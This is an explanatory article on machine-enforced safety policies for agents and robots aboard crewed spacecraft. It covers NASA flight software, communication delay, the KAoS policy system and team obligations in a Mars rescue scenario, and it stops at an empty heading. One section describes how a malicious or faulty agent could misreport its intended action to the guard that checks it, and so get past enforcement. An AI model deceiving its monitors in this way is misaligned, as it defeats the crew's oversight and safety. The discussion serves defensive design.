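# Safety policies for autonomous agents aboard crewed spacecraft

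## What software acts on its own aboard a crewed spacecraft?

Software runs most of the machinery that carries a spacecraft's crew and keeps them alive. On Orion, the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the Moon and back, the main flight computers hold over 750,000 lines of code for power, communications, navigation, temperature control and propulsion, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*. Much of that code waits for a command, but some acts without one. A smaller amount, most of it still being tested, also works out what to do next. To limit such software in every situation, engineers can give it a safety policy, an explicit rule, kept outside the software's own program, on what it may, must or must not do.

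### Automation, agents and two meanings of autonomy

An agent is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a command for each step. Plain automation also runs without such commands, but it follows steps that somebody chose beforehand. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes NASA projects of both kinds.

On the International Space Station, a single action by an astronaut started a script that powered up and configured an experiment rack. The script issued 59 commands, monitored 236 data items, and could recover from certain faults using steps its programmers had written in advance. The other project, a manager for an empty space habitat, ran in simulation. Its central planner scheduled the electrical equipment two hours ahead, within limits on power and energy and other constraints, such as a maximum of 30 minutes for which a given system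 could stay off. It produced a new plan every five minutes, or sooner if something broke. Engineers had written the constraints, but the planner generated the plans itself, and they ran to 312 steps.

The line between a script and a planner is not sharp, since a script with enough branches for faults begins to look like a planner. The difference still matters a lot to whoever approves the software. A reviewer can read 59 commands in order but can't read every plan that a planner might produce, and so has to set limits that hold for all of them. *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions* (Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2010) defines two basic forms of policy that set such limits, for simulated Mars crews of people and software. An authorisation permits or forbids an action in a given context. An obligation requires an action, or waives a requirement that would otherwise apply.

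Engineers and agent researchers use "autonomy" differently. In NASA's human-rating rules, which set the requirements and certification process for space systems that carry people, it means independence from Earth. NASA's *HR-39*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, defines an autonomous system as one that can operate without communication with, or real-time support from, mission control. The page requires a crewed system to be able to autonomously run every function whose loss would cause a catastrophic event, roughly one that kills or permanently disables a crew member or destroys the vehicle. Its guidance goes beyond the definition by also requiring that the system be able to make itself safe when the crew is absent or incapacitated.

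Agent researchers use "autonomy" to mean freedom from outside control. Smets and colleagues wanted an organisation's rules to leave its agents' autonomy intact, and concluded that agents "must be able to disobey a policy". NASA uses the word to mean independence from Earth, so a capsule that astronauts fly by hand behind the Moon counts as autonomous. A cabin robot that picks its own route while a controller in Houston watches is autonomous only in the researchers' sense. Requiring a spacecraft to be independent of Earth therefore does not mean allowing its software to ignore the crew.

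### What flies now, and what is still on trial

Flight software has the widest power to act. Orion's four flight computer modules check their operations against one another. A module that differs from the rest stops all its outputs, resets, gets the spacecraft's position from the others and rejoins them within 22 seconds. If all four fail, a different computer with independently written software takes control and can complete a re-entry.

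The fastest decision during launch is whether to abort. Before Artemis II, the programme's first crewed mission, NASA described a 44-foot tower on top of the capsule that would carry the crew of four clear of a failing rocket. *Safety First*, by Moog, a company that worked on one of the tower's motors, describes an automatic command to a system that works in milliseconds, far too fast for anyone to approve. The crew can take over manual operation of the spacecraft at any time, a power that NASA's human-rating rules require in some form, and the plan for Artemis II in 2026 included a piloting demonstration near the rocket's upper stage. The software has few choices to make because engineers settled nearly every response before launch.

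The software that manages air and power on the space station also acts on its own. According to *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025), the software in the American segment declares a fire after three consecutive smoke readings above the threshold. It then shuts down ventilation, halts the oxygen supply and, if the smoke is inside an equipment rack, cuts that rack's power. The equipment stays off until the crew or the ground switch it on again. Frank's habitat manager would use a planner to do this kind of work. The manager could detect and respond to 159 faults, but it was evaluated in eight scenarios, with simulated life support and no crew aboard.

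Robots inside the cabin have less authority. Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the station, can plan a path, recognise images and avoid hazards, so its choices mainly concern its own movement. An earlier NASA design, the Personal Satellite Assistant, gave researchers a test case for safety policies. Frank also reports a ground trial in which a robot arm handled test tubes in a mock-up of a station experiment, following plans of 50 to 70 actions. In some plans, the arm sent data to the ground and waited for confirmation before continuing. Robots may take on more physical work in future. Carroll (2026) writes in *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence* that NASA could use robots for routine tasks on long Moon missions and free the crew for science.

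Advisory software does not formally operate any equipment. NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a medical adviser built on a language model, is the current example, but an older trial gives better evidence of how crews treat such advice. For seven months, software on the space station monitored a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, diagnosed faults and proposed when to run the analyser. Astronauts managed the equipment with its help on 22 occasions, and crew and software together had an 88 per cent success rate on the analyser. Frank found that the astronauts trusted the recommendations a lot and were likely to follow them, and warns that software mistakes will then mislead the user. Software whose advice people nearly always take therefore has some real authority, even if its formal role is only to advise.

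### What distance changes

A large staff on the ground monitors all of this today. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue et al., 2024) reports 15 to 20 specialists in the front room of Mission Control and more than 80 people in the whole network during the day. They see the data almost immediately and can correct an astronaut mid-task.

Radio delay gradually takes this away. The round trip took about 3 seconds on Apollo, and Parisi and colleagues expect 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis. For Mars the delay reaches 22 minutes each way, so the crew can wait 44 minutes for an answer even if controllers reply instantly. Contact also stops completely when the Sun is between the two planets. Parisi and colleagues put that blackout at nearly two weeks. *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages* gives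 up to 78 days, depending on the communications system, with the longest outages for the systems that carry the most data.

*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, estimates which tasks must move aboard at each delay. At 5 to 10 seconds, controllers start losing the ability to oversee the crew's work. Somewhere between one and five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes they must take over all moment-to-moment running of the ship. These thresholds are notional because no crew has flown at such delays.

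The group also worked through how a real failure on the station would unfold at Mars distance. In 2013 a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down, and critical systems were in danger of overheating. Controllers restarted the loop, decided which equipment to switch off, and worked in shifts for 12 days until astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk. With a 20-minute communication delay each way, four astronauts would face about 30 alarms by themselves. Two of them would run the restart procedure while the other two decided what to power down. Controllers would not risk sending the commands from the ground because they would not know the vehicle's present state.

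Parisi and colleagues conclude that the crew must become more capable. That is surely right, but four people cannot do the work of eighty. In *When Earth is a Pale Blue Dot*, Wu argues for an integrated set of onboard technologies to support them. As software takes on more of the ground controllers' work, it will more often act when no controller can stop it in time.

### Flight rules

Apollo's controllers faced a version of this problem. Some failures left no time for discussion, so they debated their responses beforehand and wrote down what they decided as flight rules. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) defines these as agreements among managers, crews, controllers and contractors on what to do in abnormal situations in flight. The rules also settled who had the authority to act because, according to Keyser, failing to act because nobody knows whose job it is can be as disastrous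 as taking the wrong action.

A good flight rule is specific about circumstances. On Apollo 11, if the lunar module lost all telemetry early in its powered descent, the crew had to abort and dock with the command module as soon as possible. If the same failure happened after low gate, a late point in the descent, they had to continue and land. Simulations in the last 90 days or so before launch tested the rules and often exposed ones that no one could carry out, because there was too little time or the data were missing.

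Keyser estimated that about 80 per cent of the problems that arose in flight, large and small, already had a documented response. Controllers handled the rest with the same reasoning they had used to write the rules. NASA still works this way. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) gives the order of priority that the flight rules set for every mission: crew safety, then the vehicle, then mission success.

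*Minimum Equipment Lists, Flight Rules and ... Past, Present and Future* (2012) proposes software tools that would check compliance with the flight rules on missions with little ground support. Turning flight rules into machine policies is harder than it looks, because the rules have always had readers who knew why each one was there and could extend it to situations nobody had foreseen, which a program that only matches situations to rules can't do.

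### A suspected air leak

When cabin pressure starts to fall on the space station, software closes every valve that leads overboard, in case one of them is leaking. It turns off the fans so that the crew can trace the airflow and perhaps hear the leak. It also stops the automatic gas supply and powers down equipment that thin air would damage. The crew gather, check that their return vehicle is airtight, and then close off one part of the station after another until they find the leaking module.

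Their most important number is the reserve time, the minutes left until pressure reaches 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), where some key equipment stops working and the danger of oxygen starvation is close. If P is the present pressure and r the rate at which it is falling, then

reserve time = (P / r) × ln(P / 490).

The logarithm accounts for a leak slowing as the pressure behind it drops. When the reserve time falls to ten minutes, the crew must stop searching and retreat to a safe volume.

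An agent that controls the valves, gas supply and motor-driven hatches on a Mars ship could do harm by closing a hatch, even if it follows the station's limits. Closing the hatch on a leaking module may save the ship, but a pressure difference builds up across the closed hatch, sometimes so fast that no one can pull it open again, and anyone on the wrong side is cut off from the way home. Tobias and McMillan explain that station crews therefore never close a hatch between themselves and their return vehicle. Crews now also carry a light, collapsible panel that they hold over the hatchway to see which way the air is moving, without the risk of a stuck hatch.

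Whether an agent should ask Earth before acting on a cabin leak depends on how fast the cabin is losing pressure. If a cabin at 760 mmHg loses 10 mmHg per minute, the reserve time is about 33 minutes. The crew would have to stop searching for the leak after 23 minutes, but at the greatest distance from Earth an answer would take at least 44. Slower leaks can leave enough time to wait for advice. On the station, a leak counts as rapid from 0.87 mmHg per minute, and at that rate the same cabin has more than six hours of reserve time.

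An agent that always obeys orders is no safer. If it had a standing order to hold the cabin pressure steady, it would respond to the leak by letting in more gas. The gauge would fall more slowly, so the crew would overestimate their reserve time and keep searching while the ship's gas supply drained into space. An order from Earth to shut a particular hatch could be even worse, because it would be based on information about the cabin that was 44 minutes old, and somebody may have gone through that hatch since. A rule that handled these cases would have to refer to where each person is, which side of the hatch their return vehicle is on, and how old the order is.

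## How can a safety policy be written so that a machine enforces it?

To enforce a rule about hatches, a program needs terms for people, hatches and return vehicles, data on where each one is, and a point at which it can stop a hatch from closing. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed KAoS, a policy system that provides the terms and a point at which to block the action, and gets facts about the surroundings from other software. They began applying it to space station robots around 2000.

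In *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues define a policy as a precise constraint that software can enforce on what an actor does in particular circumstances, provided that the action is "machine-executable". A policy can forbid a robot to enter a module or limit its speed there, but it can't tell the robot to be careful, because software has no way to check that. Roboticists often use "policy" to mean a complete mapping from situations to actions, whereas a KAoS policy only limits or adds to choices that other software makes.

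### The Personal Satellite Assistant

The group had in mind a robot called the Personal Satellite Assistant. Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues, in *Human-Centered Design for the Personal Satellite Assistant*, describe it as a softball-sized robot that flies on ducted fans and has sensors for gas, temperature and fire. It would float beside an astronaut, show procedures, keep track of supplies, and let a scientist on Earth steer it around an experiment for a better view. NASA's Ames Research Center was building the robot, and KAoS had by then been running there for several months. The group planned to use a simulator called Brahms to study how astronauts would work with the robot.

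A robot like this needs rules because it moves among people and delicate experiments. In weightlessness it can pick up speed quickly, and even holding still takes constant correction. NASA also wanted it to do safety work. In *The Personal Satellite Assistant* (2003), Dorais and Gawdiak proposed that it could find gas leaks, stand in for failed sensors, and check a doubtful alarm before the spacecraft switched to backup systems. Two of their five planned prototypes were working at the time.

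A year later, *Red, Round "Tricorder" Prepped for Space* (2004) reported that engineers had a fully mobile version with sensors almost ready for space. They tested it in a full-scale mock-up of the station's American section, where it hung from a crane that imitated weightlessness. NASA had not decided whether to fly it, and seems never to have done so. Turchetti, Ekal and colleagues write that the station's free-flying robots began with SPHERES, a NASA experiment that arrived in 2006, and they do not name the Personal Satellite Assistant among the later ones.

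The design's central fans did reach orbit, in altered form. Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues (2026) recount in *Astrobee* how the engineers of Astrobee, which has worked on the station since 2019, considered a system of central fans derived from the older robot. They rejected it as too complicated, ran into trouble with the alternative, and came back to central fans with a simpler air chamber and more nozzles. The engineers do not mention using the policies aboard Astrobee. The evidence on how KAoS controls real machines comes from robots on the ground.

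### What an agent can do and what it may do

Bradshaw's group sorts actions into nested sets. Potential actions are all those that the ontology describes, the ontology being the formal vocabulary of actors, actions and situations in which people write the policies. Possible actions are those that somebody could plausibly carry out in the present situation. Performable actions are the ones that a particular agent could carry out itself. The policies then pick out a further set, the permitted actions, and the available actions are those that are both possible and permitted:

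performable ⊆ possible ⊆ potential

available = possible ∩ permitted

Replacing an air filter, for instance, is a potential action if the ontology contains it. It becomes possible when a spare filter is aboard and an astronaut is free to fit it. The Personal Satellite Assistant has no arms, so the action is never performable for that robot, even with permission. If a policy required the robot to get the filter changed, the robot would have to assign the job to someone else.

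KAoS has four basic types of policy, two for authorisation and two for obligation. For example, one policy might permit the robot to enter the laboratory module, and another might forbid it to enter the sleeping quarters. A third might require it to report any smoke it detects, and a fourth might waive that requirement during a combustion experiment, when smoke is expected. The waiver removes the duty to report smoke but doesn't forbid the robot to report it.

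An obligation also needs a trigger, the event that brings the duty into force. By 2008 the language could also make policies depend on many kinds of circumstances. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes policies that depend on past events, such as two failed logins in the last five days, or on spatial relations, such as keeping to an astronaut's right. With these tools an engineer could probably write most of the hatch rule. The reasoner could work out who is on which side of the hatch, given everyone's position. The engineer could include the age of an order from Earth as an attribute of the command, if other software calculated that age.

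### From an English sentence to a guard

van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, trace how a simple policy travels through the system. They want robots to beep before they move, so that people nearby have some warning.

A developer first adds the terms Robot, Beep and Move to the ontology that comes with KAoS, which had over 100 general classes and properties by 2008. Each new term goes under a general one, such as Robot under Actor and Move under Action. The ontology is written in OWL, a standard web language for definitions that software can reason with. Once the developer records that the Personal Satellite Assistant is a robot, the software can infer that every policy about robots applies to it.

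An operator then builds the policy as an English sentence by choosing words from menus. For example, the main clause might be "Robot is obligated to start performing Beep", with a second clause, "before Robot starts performing Move", to set the timing. The menus show only terms from the ontology that fit the operator's earlier choices. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier version in which the menus left out any action that no component could intercept, so an operator couldn't put a rule in force that nothing would enforce.

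The editing tool turns the sentence into OWL and sends it to a central directory, which checks it for conflicts with existing policies. If there are none, the directory compiles the policy into a kind of lookup table that lists the attributes of the action and the values the policy covers. The slow logical reasoning is done in advance, so looking up an action at the time of decision takes only a few milliseconds.

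Finally, the directory sends the table to the guards, the components that check an agent's intended actions against the policies in force. Since this policy is about robots, only the guards responsible for robots receive it. Each guard keeps its own copy and continues to work if it loses contact with the directory. That would suit a spacecraft well, though a guard out of contact also keeps enforcing rules that have since been withdrawn. When the robot's software calls for a movement, an enforcement layer intercepts the call and sends the guard a description of it, and the guard returns the requirement that the robot beep before moving.

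Van Diggelen and colleagues object to programming the same beep into the robot, which would take one line of code, because only people who can read the code would know the rule was there, and nobody could add it to a robot whose code they didn't have. Redefining Move as a beep followed by a movement would be worse, because the word would no longer have its usual meaning. An operator can also loosen the policy to require any kind of warning, so that each robot can beep or flash its lights, depending on its equipment.

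Johnson and colleagues tried the beep policy on real robots in 2006, in a mock Mars expedition with one astronaut and two robots. The astronaut asked the first robot for a photograph. The robot needed to move closer, but a policy forbade it to move because of an earlier task, so the request failed. The failure triggered obligations to tell the astronaut and, if the astronaut agreed, to try to pass the job to another robot. The second robot took over, beeped and drove off to take the picture. Without the policies, the robots could only move, beep and take pictures, so all the teamwork came from the policies.

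In another demonstration, for the US Navy, an operator put an area off limits while four robots were out working, and the robots drove around it on the way back. Each action that needed a check took about ten milliseconds longer. These trials show that the enforcement system runs on real hardware with a handful of rules, but not that it makes robots safer than careful ordinary programming. Johnson and colleagues left measuring the benefits for later.

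### How the software finds conflicts

KAoS checks for three kinds of conflict between policies. One policy may permit what another forbids, require what another waives, or require what another forbids. The last is the most serious for a robot because it will break a rule whatever it does.

Conflicts are easy to miss because people write policies at different levels of generality. Suppose a second policy forbids robots to make noise in the sleeping quarters. The two policies name different actions, so a search for matching words would miss the conflict. But if the ontology lists Beep as a kind of noise, the reasoner can infer that the beep policy requires something in the sleeping quarters that the second policy forbids. KAoS uses a theorem prover for this subsumption reasoning, which determines which classes fall inside others.

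Uszok and colleagues treat each policy as a box with one side for each thing that it specifies. With three sides, A for the actors, B for the actions and C for the circumstances, two policies are

P₁ = A₁ × B₁ × C₁ and P₂ = A₂ × B₂ × C₂.

Two policies' boxes overlap only if their actors, actions and circumstances all overlap. A rule against noise by astronauts can't conflict with the beep policy, because no robot is an astronaut. If the boxes overlap and the policies are of opposed types, they conflict.

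The software then needs to know which policy matters more. In 2003 KAoS decided this by a priority number and by date, with higher numbers and newer policies winning. It rewrote the weaker policy, cutting out the overlap and keeping the rest. If P₁ is the weaker, what remains is

(A₁\A₂ × B₁ × C₁) ∪ (A₁∩A₂ × B₁\B₂ × C₁) ∪ (A₁∩A₂ × B₁∩B₂ × C₁\C₂),

where A₁\A₂ means the actors that the first policy covers and the second does not. Each bracket becomes a new policy, unless it is empty. KAoS keeps a link to the original so that it can restore the old rule if somebody deletes the stronger one. In small tests on an ordinary PC of the time, finding and resolving conflicts took a fraction of a second. Loading each new policy into the theorem prover took about ten times as long, for reasons the developers hadn't worked out.

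People found it hard to choose sensible priority numbers and to remember how they related to one another. The 2008 version of KAoS therefore let an operator rank policies in other ways, such as by who wrote them, by how narrow they are, or by named levels of importance. If a new policy conflicts with an existing one, KAoS accepts both when their ranks differ, but rejects the new one and suggests changes when their ranks are the same. The guard then checks the accepted policies from the highest rank down and applies the first permission or prohibition that fits.

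Each of these orderings is unsafe in some situations. If newer policies always take precedence, a hasty order can override a rule that took months to agree on. Letting prohibitions override permissions protects an experiment from a clumsy robot, but it could stop a robot from helping in a fire. For a crewed ship, the sensible starting point is probably the order in NASA's flight rules, which put crew safety first, then the vehicle, then the mission. An operator could enter those as three named levels, but someone would still have to decide which level each policy belongs to, and the software can't check that judgement.

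### An invented example: smoke in the sleeping quarters

This example is made up, and no KAoS trial included it. A ship has two free-flying robots, the Personal Satellite Assistant and a camera robot. One policy bars both from the sleeping quarters to protect the crew's privacy. An operator then adds a second policy that requires the Personal Satellite Assistant to go to any compartment where a smoke alarm sounds and measure the air there.

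The robots can obey both policies except when the alarm is in the sleeping quarters and the Personal Satellite Assistant has to go in. KAoS would detect this conflict as soon as the operator tried to add the second policy, perhaps months before any fire. If both policies had the same rank, KAoS would reject the new one and make the operator choose between them.

Suppose the operator gives the smoke policy priority over the privacy policy. The method from 2003 would remove the overlap from the privacy policy and split the rest into two narrower policies. One would bar the camera robot from ever entering the sleeping quarters, and the other would bar the Personal Satellite Assistant from entering unless there is a smoke alarm inside. The middle bracket of the formula is empty because the smoke and privacy policies concern the same action, entering.

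Under the 2008 method, the guard could require the robot to enter the sleeping quarters and then refuse to let it in. The method adds an obligation but leaves the privacy policy unchanged, and as Uszok and colleagues describe it, only permissions and prohibitions determine whether an action may go ahead. The only one that applies here is the privacy policy's prohibition. A careful operator would add an explicit permission and rank it above the privacy policy.

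A worse problem, which no ranking would reveal, is a conflict that KAoS fails to detect. On the space station, the response to a fire includes shutting down the ventilation. The Personal Satellite Assistant flies by blowing air. If the ship also had a policy against moving air in a smoky compartment, sending the robot in would violate that policy. KAoS could detect the conflict only if somebody had recorded in the ontology that flying on fans moves air. Otherwise it would report that the policies were consistent, and the robot would fly in and stir up the smoke.

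### Does outside enforcement bind a faulty agent?

Uszok and colleagues present KAoS partly as protection against "buggy or malicious agents". They argue that it shouldn't matter how well the agent's program is written, because the guard and the policies are outside it. Johnson and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that accidentally received a command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed limit for taxiing, but the aircraft had no record of it and obeyed the command. An outside policy with a speed limit could have blocked the command.

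Machine enforcement is most convincing when an agent can run only through the layer that enforces the policy. Some KAoS agents ran on a modified virtual machine (the software layer that executes a program), which could cap the processor time, disk space and network traffic of anything running on it. Other agents had to cooperate a little by registering through a special component. Those that didn't register typically got very few permissions. This is a reasonable precaution, but it works only if every important resource has its own access control.

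Obligations are much harder to enforce than authorisations, because a guard can block a movement but can't make a broken beeper sound. In 2003 KAoS could enforce only authorisations, and its developers planned monitors that would detect a missed obligation afterwards and perhaps reduce the agent's permissions. Later versions sent the robot an obligation when it came due, as with the beep, but the robot still had to carry it out.

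Some duties can be turned into prohibitions. For example, an operator could forbid a robot to move unless it has beeped within the last minute. The 2008 language seems able to express this rule. A robot with a broken beeper would then stay where it was. This approach doesn't work for a duty to report a fire, because stopping a robot that fails to report doesn't get the report sent.

The guard also relies on a description of the intended action, which in the 2008 version must come from the application requesting the check. A faulty program could describe a fast movement across the cabin as a slow one, and a malicious program could do so deliberately. To constrain such an agent, engineers would need trusted code outside it to write the description, and would have to make sure that the agent had no other way to control the motors. None of the robot demonstrations involved a robot trying to get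 around its guard, so the claim rests on argument alone for malicious robots.

The guard checks requests, but hardware can fail when no request has been made. If a fan sticks at full power, the robot accelerates even though nobody ordered it to move. Johnson and colleagues accept that policies of this kind don't suit low-level real-time control.

Astrobee's engineers dealt with that risk physically. Alexandrov and colleagues report that the engineers designed for a worst-case collision at 2.1 metres per second, the highest speed the robot could reach on the longest straight run towards a window. They also gave the robot soft bumpers and put screens over its air intakes to keep out astronauts' hair. The bumpers and screens work even if all of the software is wrong. But they can't apply different rules in the sleeping quarters and the laboratory, so a ship would need policies as well.

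### Missing actions and wrong readings

Johnson and colleagues require the ontology to cover only actions that might come under a policy, and their system let any action unrelated to a current policy pass without a check. This keeps the ontology small and the robot fast. It also means that designers make a safety decision when they guess which actions might matter, before anybody has written a rule.

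Sequences of actions cause similar trouble. Suppose a policy forbids an agent to vent a module into space, and that opening an inner valve and then an outer valve would vent it. If the policies allow each valve to be opened on its own, a guard that checks one action at a time will let both through. In 2003 Uszok and colleagues reported that KAoS did not yet reason adequately from small actions to the larger ones they make up. The Mars trial later handled one simple case, in which a ban on moving stopped a photograph. Van Diggelen and colleagues, working on duties that fall on a whole team, added a way to record that a sequence counts as some larger action in a given context, but someone still has to anticipate the sequence.

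When an action reaches the guard and no policy covers it, KAoS applies a default. An operator sets the default for each domain, which is a group of agents and people under common rules. The default is either to forbid the action, in what Uszok and colleagues call a "tyrannical" domain, or to permit it, in a "laissez-faire" domain.

Default prohibition is surely the right choice for a spacecraft's valves and hatches. But in an emergency that nobody foresaw, a robot with no permission for the useful action must wait for a person to write one, and that person may be busy dealing with the emergency. Default prohibition also misses some actions. In the 2003 design, separate enforcers intercept particular classes of action, and an action that no enforcer intercepts never reaches the guard, so the default doesn't stop it.

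A mixture of permission and prohibition looks better than either default alone. Because a default covers a whole domain, an operator who wants to be strict about valves but relaxed about looking around has to write that into the policies. One way is to leave the default at permission, forbid robots to operate any equipment, and then permit particular tasks with higher-ranked policies. The robot could look around freely and report what it found, but it could not open a valve unless a policy specifically permitted it. This only works if the ontology classes every valve as equipment.

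If the description of an action lacks some value, the 2003 version assumes that a prohibition applies and that a permission doesn't. For example, if a robot banned from the sleeping quarters lost track of its position, the guard would refuse to let it through any doorway, because any of them might lead there. That protects privacy, but it could also keep the robot from reaching an astronaut who needs help.

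Wrong information is more dangerous than missing information because the guard treats it as true. Guards rely on sensors and databases that engineers connect to them, and in 2008 Uszok and colleagues still listed uncertain information as a subject for future research. A second sensor can help. Dorais and Gawdiak imagined the Personal Satellite Assistant detecting that its own readings disagreed with a fixed sensor's, and ground controllers sending a second robot to find out which was right. In the smoke example, a false alarm would mean the crew lost some privacy while the robot checked the air. A smoke detector that failed to sound would be more serious, because the duty to investigate would never begin.

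A no-entry rule depends most on the robot's reading of its own position. Dorais and Gawdiak chose to have their robot locate itself with cameras and motion sensors, without beacons around the station, and admitted that computers were still worse at this than many simple animals. More than twenty years later, Alexandrov and colleagues call localization Astrobee's biggest continuing challenge. Astrobee sometimes gets lost, and an astronaut may have to carry it back to its dock. A lost robot could drift into the sleeping quarters without its guard detecting a violation, because the guard would be checking the wrong position.

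## How does a duty to keep the crew safe reach each member of a team?

The most important rule on a crewed mission is that the crew must stay safe at all times. Unlike a rule that robots must beep before they move, it doesn't specify who must do what. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat it as a collective obligation, a duty that falls on a team as a whole, and wrote KAoS policies that translate it into duties for the team's members.

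Their test case came from the Mission Execution Crew Assistant (MECA), a project that the European Space Agency funded to work out what support a crew on Mars would need. *The Mission Execution Crew Assistant*, by Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues, proposes giving each astronaut an "ePartner", a personal software assistant that helps diagnose problems and plan a response.

The scenario has five astronauts and two rovers. Herman is in the habitat, and Anne and Albert are outside with the rovers. Benny and Brenda are collecting rocks elsewhere when Benny's spacesuit fails. He will soon have hypothermia, so someone must bring him in, and people with medical skills must treat him.

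### Why no one can simply "ensure safety"

Before a team can act on a duty to keep the crew safe, somebody has to break it down into actions such as driving and nursing. A robot can be programmed to beep, but probably no agent has a single action that ensures safety. The right breakdown depends on what has gone wrong, so van Diggelen and colleagues think it is hard to decide in advance who should carry it out. The members also differ in what they can do, since a rover can carry Benny but can't nurse him.

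Giving each team member a duty to keep the crew safe isn't enough. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, use a formal logic to show that a group can have a duty that none of its members has alone. In one of their examples, Angela and Bob see someone drowning. They will save the person if they both swim or both use the motor dinghy, but the person will drown if they choose differently. Angela has no reason to prefer either option until she knows which one Bob will choose. Once they agree on a plan, each has a duty to do their part in it, which Tamminga and Hindriks call a member obligation.

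The plan has to be specific enough. Suppose it requires only that one of the two rovers fetch Benny. Each rover may then stay where it is, because the plan allows for the other one to go, and Benny freezes although neither rover has broken the plan. Tamminga and Hindriks call a plan closed if this can't happen. If B is the set of combinations of actions that the plan allows, B is closed when

(aᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ∈ B for all a, b ∈ B and every member i,

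where aᵢ is what member i does in combination a, and b₋ᵢ is what everyone else does in b. The rover plan allows (go, stay) and (stay, go). Taking one rover's part from each gives (stay, stay), which is not in the set, so the plan is not closed. If a plan is closed and every combination in it fulfils the group's duty, the group succeeds as long as each member does their part. The simplest way to get a closed plan is to name the rover that goes.

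### How a plan can count as safety

KAoS also needs a link between the plan and the duty, which Van Diggelen and colleagues provide with rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, bringing Benny to the habitat and nursing him counts as ensuring safety in the context of his suit failure at 11:00. The ontology stores the plan as a subclass of ensuring safety, so once the plan's steps have the status "performed", the reasoner infers that the team has ensured safety.

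An agent complies with an obligation if the required action counts as done before the deadline. It can therefore comply by delegating the work or by carrying out a plan that counts as the action.

The reasoner checks whether the steps are complete, not whether Benny has recovered. If the treatment failed, the software would still record that the team had ensured his safety. People use the same form of rule for social facts, such as a painted line counting as the goal line in a football match, but those facts become true by being declared, and a patient's recovery does not. A careful planner could add a final step, such as confirming that his temperature is back to normal.

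A counts-as rule lets agents do something other than what their original obligation named, so whoever writes one has a lot of power. For that reason, van Diggelen and colleagues allow only a leader to create plans.

### The twelve policies

The group's workshop paper lists twelve policies in four sets. A conference abstract on the same work counts fifteen but doesn't list them.

The leader set has four policies. A leader must adopt the team's collective obligation as a personal one, and members must notify the leader when something triggers it. The leader may ask members to perform actions and may create plans. In the MECA ontology, observing a safety-critical event triggers the obligation. A suit failure is one such event, so Brenda's observation brings the policies into effect.

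Three coordination policies keep the steps in order. An agent that finishes a requested action must notify whoever requested it. If it knows who has the next step, it must notify that agent, and then it no longer has to notify the requester. This exemption has a higher priority than the first policy.

Three more policies apply when there is no leader. An agent that knows of the trigger and can fulfil the duty must take the leader's role by registering with the KAoS directory. The directory accepts a new leader only if no other is available, so the first to register gets the role. An agent that can't fulfil the duty must notify the whole team, unless it heard about the trigger from a teammate. Without that exception, the members would keep sending one another the same alarm.

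The two configuration policies are optional. One forbids requests that tell an agent who has the next step, and the other forbids requests to the team as a whole.

Keeping all this in policies makes the agents simple. A new rover could join the team regardless of its programming language, as long as it could consult a guard.

### Eight teams from three choices

Ten of the policies are the same in every team. The designer makes three further choices, each with two options, so there are eight kinds of team.

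| Choice | More central authority | More independent members | How the designer sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A leader holds the post beforehand | A member volunteers when needed | Appoint a leader or leave the post empty |
| Task allocation | Requests go to individuals | Requests go to the whole team | Turn the ban on team requests on or off |
| Plan coordination | The leader starts each step | Members pass the work to one another | Turn the ban on coordinated requests on or off |

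One of the eight teams is centralised in all three respects and one in none. Van Diggelen and colleagues say the best choice depends on the circumstances. They left out intermediate designs, such as a fixed line of succession, which would probably suit a small crew better than fully centralised or fully decentralised leadership.

### One rescue, two teams

The workshop paper prints the full sequence of events for the two extremes.

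| Stage | Most centralised team | Most independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Brenda notifies Herman | Brenda notifies all six other members, including Benny |
| Leadership | Herman already leads | Anne volunteers |
| Planning | Herman creates a plan | Anne creates a plan |
| Requests | Herman asks one agent at a time | Anne sends the team all three requests at once, with their order |
| Transport | Rover 1 brings Benny in and reports to Herman | Rover 1 volunteers, brings Benny in and notifies the team |
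| Surgery | Albert operates at Herman's request and reports back | Albert volunteers, operates and notifies the team |
| Nursing | Anne nurses Benny at Herman's request and reports back | Herman volunteers and nurses Benny |

In the centralised team, the guard tells Herman not to send coordinated requests. He has to wait for each report before making the next request, and the others needn't know that their work is part of a larger plan.

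In the independent team, each of Anne's requests becomes a separate small collective obligation. Under the policies for a missing leader, someone then takes the leader's role to fulfil it, so Rover 1, Albert and Herman each lead in turn. Since the directory accepts only one leader at a time, each presumably gives up the role before the next one takes it. The first to register gets the job, which also solves the problem of the two rovers as long as one of them volunteers.

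The independent team needs 36 messages and the centralised team needs seven, if a message to the whole team counts once for each of the other six members. But anyone in the independent team who sees a problem can act on it without waiting for orders. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect a central authority to be better at giving the most important tasks to the best agents, and they think it may make responsibility easier to trace afterwards.

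Radio delay makes it more important how a team is coordinated. If the appointed leader were a controller on Earth, 22 minutes away by radio, each request would reach Mars 44 minutes after the report that prompted it. Three requests sent one at a time would therefore add 132 minutes of waiting to Benny's rescue. The wait would fall to 44 minutes if the controller sent all three together and let the members pass the work on, and there would be almost no wait if the leader were on Mars.

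### When the leader doesn't answer

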